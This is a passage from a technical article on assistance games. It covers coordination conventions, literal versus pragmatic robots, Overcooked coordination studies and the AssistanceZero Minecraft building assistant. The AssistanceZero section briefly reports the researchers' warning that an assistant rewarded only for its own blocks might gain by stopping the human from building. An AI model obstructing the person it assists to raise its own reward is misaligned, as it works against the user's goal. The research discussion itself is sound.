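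Coverage has diminishing returns. Toolbox A adds three tools to an empty selection, but only the drill if C is already there. Functions with this property are called submodular. Formally, if *S′* is a subset of *S* and *x* is in neither, then *f* is submodular when

$$f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S)\le f(S'\cup\{x\})-f(S').$$

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that all their one-exchange games have this structure, including those in which the human's action affects the reward directly. They treat the robot's policy as a set *S* of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the robot's reply. The human chooses whichever pair is best for her, so the value of the policy for a given θ is

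$$V_\theta(S)=\max_{(a^H,a^R)\in S}R(a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

A new pair helps the human only if it beats the best pair already in the set, and a larger set is harder to beat. The set's value is therefore submodular for each θ, and so is its average over θ. The planner may choose only sets that give the robot exactly one reply to each human action.

Diminishing returns make it possible to find a reasonably good answer quickly. In the coverage problem, a planner can repeatedly add whichever set covers the most new items. Adding all *k* sets from the best selection would close the gap between the planner's coverage and the optimum, so at least one of those sets would close 1/*k* or more of it. Each choice the planner makes therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and after *k* choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the optimum. This bound is 25 per cent for two choices and rises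 towards 1/e, about 37 per cent, as *k* grows. With the toolboxes, the planner takes C first and then A or B, which covers five of the six tools.

The general game needs a more elaborate method because each human action must have its own reply. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the planner choose fractions of pairs, which makes the problem concave, and then round the fractions to a real policy. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best fixed pair's. They prove that efficient learning methods cannot in general approach a larger share unless RP = NP, where RP is the class of problems that randomized methods can solve quickly with errors in only one direction.

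These results are consistent with the 2016 reduction, which cuts the computation needed from doubly exponential to exponential. The reduction makes an assistance game much easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP, but the 2026 theorem shows that some assistance games remain hard. The results do not imply that a typical game loses 37 per cent of its value, because the limit applies to what a fast method can guarantee for every game.

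### Measuring the shortfall

Every finite game has a team-optimal pair of policies that depends only on the state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. But a designer cannot say that the robot follows its half of that pair unless an exact solver has finished. A robot in use will usually run an approximation, and someone has to measure how far it falls short of the optimum.

General error bounds may be too loose to help. Malik and colleagues prove that the error of their point-based solver is at most

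$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest distance from any belief that can arise to the nearest one in the sample. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 400ε. No plan in the cooking game is worth more than 1, so the bound says nothing useful unless ε is below 0.0025. If the human never makes a mistake, ten recipes can produce at most 1,023 beliefs from a given start, and the solver could include them all and bring ε to zero. With thirty recipes there could be more than a billion.

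A designer can also test the approximation on games small enough to solve exactly, though success on these does not guarantee success on larger games. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) combined the coordinator's method with a neural network and tested it on two games with up to tens of thousands of states. The combined method found an optimal joint policy in most runs of both games.

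For a larger game, one can calculate an upper limit on the optimal value by assuming that the robot knows θ. This takes comparatively little computation, since it requires only solving one ordinary MDP for each θ and averaging the results. In the three-value office-supplies game, a designer who did not know the optimum could use this limit to work out that expert demonstration falls short of the optimum by at most about 1.37 points, close to the true shortfall of 1.36.

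The limit is less informative when the human has too few ways to express what she wants. For example, with three drinks and two mug positions, a robot that knew θ would earn 1, but the best possible pair earns 0.9. A plan worth 0.9 would then seem to fall short by 0.1 even though it is optimal. All these comparisons also assume the human carries out her half of the plan, so they measure only the loss from imperfect computation.

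## Giving the robot its half of the solution

A solver for the coordinator's problem returns one policy for the robot and one for the human, but a designer can install only the robot's. The human's policy specifies what she should do for each θ, and she has usually never seen it, so the value of the robot's policy depends on what she does instead.

### What a mismatched convention costs

In the best joint policy for the three-value office-supplies game, the staple lover (θ = 0.2) makes two staples, the nearly indifferent human (θ = 0.49) makes one of each, and the paperclip lover (θ = 0.8) makes two paperclips. The robot then makes more of the same. This convention is natural because each bundle resembles what the human wants more of. The figures below are calculated from the payoffs given earlier and do not come from any of the papers.

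Suppose the pair reversed the convention, so that the human made staples to signal a taste for paperclips and made paperclips to signal a taste for staples. The staple lover would earn 0.4 from her own two paperclips and 72 from the robot's 90 staples, a total of 72.4. The paperclip lover would also get 72.4, and the nearly indifferent human would still get 51. The average is (72.4 + 51 + 72.4) / 3 = 65.27, only 0.80 below the optimum.

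Neither player can improve on this alone. If the staple lover went back to making staples, she would gain 1.2 on her own bundle, but the robot would reply with 90 paperclips, worth 18 to her instead of 72. The robot can't gain either, because it learns θ exactly and already gives each human her best reply. The reversed pair is therefore person-by-person optimal. So are the other four pairs in which each θ has its own bundle and the robot replies to match.

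The table shows what happens when the two halves come from different pairs.

| Robot's rule | Human's behaviour | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.49 | θ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 73.60 | 51.00 | 73.60 | 66.07 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 72.40 | 51.00 | 72.40 | 65.27 |
| Natural | Expert demonstration | 73.60 | 46.92 | 73.60 | 64.71 |
| Always 50 of each | Makes what she likes best | 51.60 | 51.02 | 51.60 | 51.41 |
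| Reversed | Natural | 19.60 | 51.00 | 19.60 | 30.07 |
| Natural | Reversed | 18.40 | 51.00 | 18.40 | 29.27 |

A reversed robot paired with a natural human averages 30.07. The staple lover makes two staples, worth 1.6, and receives 90 paperclips, worth 18. She would do much better with a robot that ignored her. So a robot can follow its half of a nearly optimal pair perfectly and still be worse than one that ignores its user.

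The robot's best choice depends on how sure it is about her convention. Suppose it gives probability *q* to the natural convention and 1 − *q* to the reversed one, and sees her make two staples. The mean of θ is then 0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 0.8 − 0.6*q*. The robot should make 90 staples only if this mean is below 4/9, which requires *q* to be above about 59 per cent. It should make 90 paperclips only if *q* is below about 41 per cent. In between, it does best to make 50 of each, as it would with no information from her.

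The third row is more encouraging. The human gives an expert demonstration without having agreed to any joint plan, yet the team-optimal robot still averages 64.71 with her, which is the best any robot could do with an expert in this game. The robot's half keeps nearly all its value here because the human's half of the team optimum is almost exactly what she would do anyway.

That protection exists because the bundles have some value of their own, which makes one convention more obvious than the rest. When a person asks for tea or coffee by the position of her mug, neither of her two possible codes is more obvious, and further optimization cannot choose between them.

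### The coordination problem

This difficulty is older than assistance games. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier studied agents that share one utility function and considered two remedies. Someone can impose a convention, such as traffic law, or the agents can learn one, as two people might if they keep meeting in a corridor.

Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, pointed out that the coordination problem also makes it harder to plan ahead. An agent can't tell how much a situation is worth unless it knows whether the agents will coordinate once they are in it. His solution was to add the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world, so that agents can plan around the risk of miscoordination.

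Suppose two agents can take a safe job worth 6 to the team, or try a risky job worth 10 if they pick the same side and 0 if they do not. If they choose sides at random, the risky job is worth 5 on average, so they should take the safe job if they work together only once. If they instead work together indefinitely with discount factor γ = 0.9, and stick to whichever side first succeeds, the value *V* of trying the risky job satisfies *V* = ½ × 100 + ½ × 0.9*V*. This gives about 91, compared with 60 for always taking the safe job. The planner can compute this correctly only if the state records whether the agents have already found a match.

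The coordinator in the 2016 theorem leaves out this part of the state because she gives both players their prescriptions, so they always match. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defer Boutilier's problem to future work. In their conclusion, they concede that nobody can program both actors, but suggest that the computed solution might still help train people to be better teachers. They add that it remains to be solved how "two independent actors arrive at policies that are mutual best responses".

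### Agents that learned to play with themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, ran an early test of what happens when people play with one half of a machine-made pair. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both cooks know what the soup is worth, so there is no hidden θ, and the experiment isolates coordination.

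Researchers had already trained very strong players of Go and StarCraft through self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play works better for competitive games than for cooperative ones. The agent gains if an opponent makes an unexpected mistake, and in their competitive example it expects 3 points and gets 7. A partner's unexpected move hurts both players, and in their cooperative example the agent expects 8 points and gets 1.

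The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of similar agents. They also wrote a planner that computes a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, takes its own first step, and replans after seeing what its partner did. This planner almost literally gives the robot its half of the solution. All three kinds of agent did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated human, a program trained to imitate recorded human play. The planner lost much of its score because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as it did.

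Sixty people then each played with one of the trained agents in five kitchens. The agents trained through self-play (p = 0.01) or in a population of agents (p < 0.01) scored significantly lower than one trained with a model of human play. The failures looked like clashes of convention. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, an agent waited for soup at the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one.

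The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people adapted. One agent kept taking the same delivery route even when someone was standing in it, and its partners learned to stay out of its way. In effect, the people had to do the coordinating, by working out the robot's half of the solution and supplying the other half themselves.

### Later work on unfamiliar partners

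These results date from 2019, and each agent had trained in a single kitchen. Many researchers have since tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, mostly by training them with varied simulated ones.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) supports the idea that variety helps. Its method, CoMeDi, generates different conventions and trains one agent to work with all of them. Twenty-five people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, and only the CoMeDi agent beat the average that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The convention from ordinary self-play suited people's behaviour in only half of the situations where conventions differed.

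Training partners that follow different conventions can all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every simulated partner trained to maximize the score cooks onion soup. An agent trained with those partners ruins the soup of a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. For an assistance game, the lack of variety in wishes is the more serious gap, since the robot needs experience with different values of θ as well as different ways of signalling them.

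Much smaller departures from what a robot expects can also make it fail. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that, even in the simplest kitchen, people can still stall the agents from the 2019 study, including the one trained with a human model. If someone leaves plates on several counters, an agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another remedy, training one agent in many kitchens in the hope that it would have to learn more general habits. Jha and colleagues later tried this and found that even self-play agents then worked better with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that varying the kitchens is not enough. In a simple task where both players must meet at one of two places, agents trained this way dealt well with new locations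 but not with new partners. When both were new, these agents scored about half as much as an agent that had also practised with varied partners. In one cooking situation, some self-play agents preferred to put an onion in the nearest pot and others to carry it left, so training in many kitchens had not led them all to the same convention.

The researchers combined both kinds of variety and tested the resulting agent with 73 people in two kitchens. It scored significantly higher than five rivals, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the rivals had trained in those two. This is good evidence that an agent can work with people who never agreed to a convention. But both players knew the objective in these games, so the result doesn't show that the agent could work out what its partner wanted.

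### Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

In an assistance game, the robot has to decide how much to infer from the human's actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal human, who simply pursues her objective, from a pedagogic human, who chooses her actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a robot that assumes she is pedagogic is often called pragmatic.

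They give the example of a robot that needs to learn whether it may walk on some grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the human take the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third, and the pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. If the human was teaching, the literal robot has updated too little, but if she was not, there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed while the pragmatic robot is certain it is forbidden.

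Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mismatches is never worse than the other. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the robot's best response to her. Let $H_1$ be the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and let $R_1$ be the pragmatic robot, the best response to $H_1$. In any common-payoff game, the four pairs then rank as in the table, from best at the top to worst at the bottom, with ties allowed.

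| Human | Robot | Why this pair does at least as well as the one below it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$ |
| Pedagogic | Literal | With $R_0$, the pedagogic human does no worse than the literal one |
| Literal | Literal | $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$ |
| Literal | Pragmatic | – |

A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who is not teaching. This makes it safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a person isn't teaching than to wrongly assume that they are, but the pragmatic robot still ranks first if people do teach.

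To see how this works with people, Milli and Dragan used data Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points a step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others knew that a learner would watch their path and then act in a different grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the recorded paths to simulated literal and pragmatic robots and measured how often each guessed the right reward function.

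As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the teachers, though the difference was not statistically significant. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

One reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers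 must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of the teachers did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse guesses about objectives. In their example, three people want A and six want B, but the robot starts by giving A and B equal weight. One person in three in each group does something ambiguous. With a model that gets these frequencies exactly right, the robot still considers A and B equally likely after an ambiguous action. A model that overstates how often the second group acts ambiguously makes the robot lean towards B, which is right in two cases out of three. The less accurate model leads to better guesses partly because its error offsets the error in the robot's prior. Designers who test a human model only on how well it predicts actions would miss this.

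### The reply of 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac dispute the conclusion that literal robots are safer. Their block-building example has the same structure as the grass example. Someone who wants the wide shape has only one good move, placing her block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top.

Let *b* be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. If she places her block at the side, a literal robot's belief rises to

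$$\frac{b\times 1}{b\times 1+(1-b)\times\frac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that she never makes a mistake and she has no clearer move. It exceeds ½ only if *b* is above ⅓, so a literal robot that starts below ⅓ builds the tall shape whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac escape the ceiling by having the robot reason through one more exchange. It imagines a human who is dealing with a literal robot, and supposes that this literal robot sometimes errs, choosing better replies more often than worse ones. At *b* = 0.2, with their formula and a moderate level of noise, the imagined robot puts its block at the side 34 per cent of the time after she has gone to the side. After she has gone on top, it knows that she wants the tall shape and wrongly puts its own block on top only 12 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct block and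 −1 for a wrong one, the human's expected scores are then:

| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Now each shape has its own best first move. When the real robot sees a block at the side, it is certain that she wants the wide shape, and the pair scores 2 whichever shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this convention to a Schelling point, a solution that people choose because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. Here, the way she would behave if she were working alone stands out.

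They call a game action-separable if this reasoning gives every θ its own signal without reducing the reward. The method is optimal in such games because the pair earns as much as a team in which the robot already knows θ, which is the most any pair can earn. Given the values for a fully informed team, checking the condition and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. Games with more goals than human actions are never action-separable, so the class excludes the cases where signalling is hardest.

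The convention also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If she wants the tall shape, starting on top is better for her by 0.44 in the table. If the imagined robot is ten times as sensitive to differences in score, that advantage shrinks to about 0.0025. If the robot never errs, the advantage disappears, because she gets the tall shape either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume a perfectly rational human, who would act on any advantage, but a real person might not notice a very small one.

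Does this answer Milli and Dragan? The average scores at *b* = 0.2, which are again simple arithmetic, are as follows.

| | Human teaches | Human does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The theorem's ranking holds, and when people do not teach, the literal robot has the higher average. But the two robots fail different people. The literal robot gives 0 to everyone who wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot always gives them 2, even if they have never thought about teaching, because starting at the side is their only good move. It fails people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, and they could have avoided the loss by starting on top.

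Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the result, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In this example, the pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever she does, so her block decides the shape. The literal robot always does the opposite of what she did, which cancels her choice.

For a designer who cares about the average, the pragmatic robot is better when *b* is below ⅓ and the share of people who teach exceeds (1 − 3*b*)/(1 − *b*). This threshold is 50 per cent at *b* = 0.2 and 78 per cent at *b* = 0.1. Above ⅓, the two robots behave identically, so the choice between them doesn't matter. If 70 per cent of people taught, as in Milli and Dragan's simulation, the pragmatic robot would have the higher average for any *b* between about 0.13 and ⅓.

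Each paper therefore seems right about the quantity it measures, but the evidence is uneven. Milli and Dragan used paths chosen by real people, though only simulated robots learned from them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed their results for the block example over a range of priors and noise levels, without human participants. Nobody has yet shown that people who interact with a pragmatic robot discover the control it gives them.

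### Learning a convention by playing

Players who have not agreed on a convention may be able to learn one through repeated play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analysed how this could work in their repeated game, which lasts *T* rounds and lets the assistant see the reward after each one. In the office-supplies game, a reversed robot that saw a reward of 19.6 after replying to two staples with 90 paperclips would soon try something else. In a standard assistance game, the robot would never find out that its reply had scored badly, because it does not see the reward.

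They measure performance by regret, which compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Since no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in every game, they compare with that fraction of the best pair's total:

$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\max_{\pi^H,\pi^R}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H,\pi^R)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t,\pi^R_t).$$

The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. When the human puts her mug on the left, the "left" learner chooses a drink, observes the reward and updates, while the "right" learner doesn't change. The assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives.

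The human's method is more demanding. In each round she works out what a central planner would choose for both players, given every θ so far, and carries out her half of that plan, even if the assistant has not yet learned its half. Each time her plan changes, the assistant has to relearn what her actions mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the total regret is at most the planner's regret, plus the regret added while the assistant catches up, plus a small term for bad luck. They therefore design the human's algorithm to change her plan rarely and the assistant's to adapt quickly.

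The regret then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving that shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code from the start, the regret grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and four times as many rounds are enough. The code translates sequences of human actions into complete policies for the assistant, so when the human's plan changes, she can spell out the new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. The players must agree on this code before the game begins, and whether they can learn as quickly without a prior agreement is an open question.

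These rates describe the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. In a game with three actions for each player and rewards between 0 and 1, the slower bound is uninformative until *T* exceeds about a billion, assuming its unstated constant is 1. The corresponding threshold with a shared code is about five million. Actual learning could be much faster, since these are worst-case limits and the researchers say that their dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The benchmark is also low for some games. In the three-value office-supplies game, 1 − 1/e of the optimum is about 41.8, less than the 51.41 from a robot that ignores the human.

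The more basic limitation is that the theorem prescribes an algorithm for the human too. The assistant can use any learner that keeps up with changes well enough, but the human must run the planner's calculation every round and switch policies only when the calculation calls for it. The theorem removes the need to program both players with one joint plan in advance, but it gives no guarantee for a human who learns in her own way. It also requires the sequence of θs to be fixed before play begins, so it does not cover a person whose wishes change in response to what the assistant has done for her.

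## Planning against a fixed model of the human

A designer who cannot choose the human's policy can still try to predict it. If the human follows a known policy, she becomes part of the robot's environment. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP, called an assistance POMDP, in which it chooses only its own policy. Researchers describe both this step and the 2016 construction as reducing the game to a POMDP, so readers have to check which one a writer means.

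### Two reductions side by side

| | Coordinator POMDP | Assistance POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Human's rule | The solver chooses it | The designer supplies it |
| Hidden state | (*s*, θ) | (*s*, θ), plus anything the human's rule requires her to remember |
| Action | A prescription δ for the human and an action for the robot | An action for the robot |
| Observation | The next state and the human's action, which is δ(θ) | The next state and the human's action, which has probability $\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$ |
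| Solution | A policy for each player | A policy for the robot |
| Guarantee | No joint policy has a higher value | No other robot policy has a higher value with this human |

The assistance POMDP has almost the same hidden states as the coordinator's problem but far fewer actions. In the cooking game with ten recipes, the robot has four actions, compared with 4,194,304 for the coordinator. Planning against a fixed human can still be hard, since it is PSPACE-complete in general.

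The two guarantees coincide if the designer supplies the human's half of a team-optimal pair, because the robot's best response then forms a team-optimal pair with it. With any other human rule, the robot's policy is still a best response to that rule but may not belong to any team-optimal pair.

### From hidden goals to assistance games

The assistance POMDP is older than the CIRL game. Fern and colleagues were using the name "assistant POMDP" in 2007, for a model whose hidden state was the person's goal. In the hidden-goal MDP of 2014, Fern and colleagues made the person's policy one of the items in the definition, alongside the states and rewards, and noted that it "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant uses that policy to interpret what she does. In the notation of assistance games, its belief changes by

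$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta).$$

The coordinator's update has the same form, except that its last factor is always 0 or 1.

Fern and colleagues expected people to reveal their goals quickly just by pursuing them. Their assistant therefore alternates between updating its belief about the user's goal and choosing an action with little or no look-ahead, and it seldom needs to act only to gather information. They tested it in two simple computer games and a tool for finding folders, and it substantially reduced the user's effort in all three.

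Shah and co-authors applied the idea to assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *AssistanceZero*, they showed that once the human's policy is fixed, the robot's best response is the solution to a single-agent POMDP. A reward-learning system first estimates a reward function and then acts on the estimate. A POMDP policy combines estimating and acting, so a robot can begin with the parts of a task it is sure about and leave the rest until it knows more.

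*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adapts these definitions to an extreme case, in which the agent can learn nothing about the reward function until a certain time, when the human tells it exactly what the function is. Until then, the agent has to balance the reward it expects now against its ability to do well later under whichever function the human names. For example, a robot that will hear at noon whether the human wants tea or coffee can boil the water beforehand, because both drinks need it.

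### How the human's policy becomes the observation model

Suppose that in the three-value office-supplies game, the designer has watched many people and found that they make the bundle worth most to them 80 per cent of the time, and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. The figures in this example and the next follow from the payoffs given earlier, not from any of the papers.

| Human makes | Probability if θ = 0.2 | If θ = 0.49 | If θ = 0.8 | Mean of θ afterwards | Best reply |
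|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 90 staples |
| One of each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| Two paperclips | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 90 paperclips |

The three columns of probabilities are the observation model, like the carer's figures for how often a hungry or sated baby cries. Each row gives the weights for Bayes' rule. Everyone is equally likely to make one of each, so seeing this doesn't change the robot's beliefs, and it makes 50 of each, which was already its best choice. The average total is 59.59, the highest any robot can achieve with people who behave this way.

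The plan leaves out the human's incentive to teach. At θ = 0.49 she averages 47.14, but she could get 51 by always making one of each, since the robot would respond by making 50 of each. The average over all three humans would then rise to 60.88. The planner cannot count on this improvement because the table fixes how often she makes each bundle. A robot that plans this way still has a reason to learn, and it will ask questions if the model includes her answers, but it will expect her to teach only if the model includes her teaching.

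In return, the human and the robot do not have to agree on anything beforehand. If people in an office make paperclips when they want staples, the designer can enter the probabilities of those choices into the human model, and the planner will compute the robot's matching replies. The designer could also watch the tea drinker for a week to learn which code she uses for her mug.

### A human who anticipates the robot and makes mistakes

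Malik and colleagues took a middle course, which their modified Bellman update made possible. Their human works out what each action is worth given the robot's plan σ, including the robot's later replies, but she does not always choose the best one. In the most common version she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses with probability

$$\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta,\sigma)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a)\big)}.$$

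Here $Q_\sigma$ is the value of the action to her, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. An action worth one point more than another is $e^\beta$ times as likely. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Because $Q_\sigma$ depends on the robot's plan, the human's action probabilities do too. The solver computes a new table of these probabilities for each plan it evaluates, then averages $Q_\sigma$ over her possible actions instead of taking the maximum. Every action now has nonzero probability under every θ, so a single mistake cannot make the robot permanently rule out what she really wants.

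Suppose β = 0.1 in the three-value game. If the robot follows its natural rule and makes more of whatever the human made, a staple lover makes two staples about 90 per cent of the time. The nearly indifferent human makes one of each only 45 per cent of the time, because the alternatives earn her only 4 to 6 points less. The next table compares the natural rule with one that differs only in how the robot responds when the human makes one of each.

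| Robot's reply to one of each | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.49 | θ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of each (natural rule) | 71.3 | 48.3 | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| 90 staples | 73.2 | 46.4 | 73.2 | 64.2 |

The second rule is the best of the robot's 27 rules against this human. A staple lover who makes one of each by mistake still gets her staples. A paperclip lover also gains, because making one of each is now so bad for her that she almost never does it. The nearly indifferent human loses about 2 points.

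Neither rule reaches the team optimum of 66.07. When the human always chooses her best action, the highest-value robot plan belongs to the best pair of plans, because she could not improve on her response to it. A Boltzmann-rational human could do better, but the formula fixes her behaviour, so the solver finds the best robot plan for a human who makes these mistakes. In this example, that plan is not the robot's half of the team optimum.

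Malik and colleagues tested several combinations of simulated people and robots in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. Simulated people who taught the robot by taking its plan into account got the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even when their choices were noisy. Those who cooked as if they were alone got it about 70 per cent of the time if they were rational and about 40 per cent if they were not. In a pilot study with real people, which the researchers call "very preliminary", they found some signs that people teach a robot they are working with.

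### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied the assistance POMDP to a far larger problem. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the house plan, θ. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier work had used fewer than 20 goals. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The pair gains a point for each block placed or broken correctly and loses a point for each mistake. The plans came from houses that people had built freely in an earlier study, and the researchers held some out for testing.

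They first fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. An untrained assistant that does not know the plan mostly places wrong blocks, and its reward also depends on the human's actions, so it learns little except that building loses points. After much tuning, the best version built 7 per cent of the house. It was rewarded only for its own blocks, so it and the human no longer shared the same payoff. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

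The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, but in this game both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. The search samples human actions from the action predictions and averages the reward over the block predictions.

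| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once trained, the assistant did just as well without the tree search, so its lead over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

### Building the model of the human

All of these figures depend on a simulated human, and the researchers compared eight ways to make one. They trained two models by reinforcement learning to build houses alone, one of which used PPO and approximated Boltzmann rationality. They based the other six on recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the rest an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. Three of the six models imitated the recordings, and the other three used piKL,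 which combines imitation with tree search to favour actions that both score well and resemble what a person would do.

| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone (cross-entropy) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

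The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Pure imitation predicted people best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximizing models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best.

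The assistant that used the combined model from the last table built 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers compared it with two assistants trained more like existing AI products. One learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict the human's next action and acted only when confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was the same model, trained further to imitate the experienced helper, which corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot. These two assistants built 2 and 3 per cent of the house and saved the human about five actions.

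The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly, but it doesn't compare the two directly. The researchers' reason is that people would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether moving left is more helpful than moving up.

### The study with people

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The order of the conditions varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5.

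| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, when a wall was too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. No one had agreed on this signal with it beforehand, but it had learned enough about houses and builders to infer that a person who breaks a block probably doesn't want its neighbours either.

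This is good evidence that planning against a model can produce an assistant that helps people who have no agreement with it, though the sample was small and the task was a game. The study does not test the 2016 theorem, because the researchers supplied the human's policy and AssistanceZero approximated a best response to it. They did not compute a team-optimal pair for the Minecraft game, so the study can't show how far this human and assistant fall short of one. "Solving" assistance games, in the paper's title, means finding a good response to a human model.

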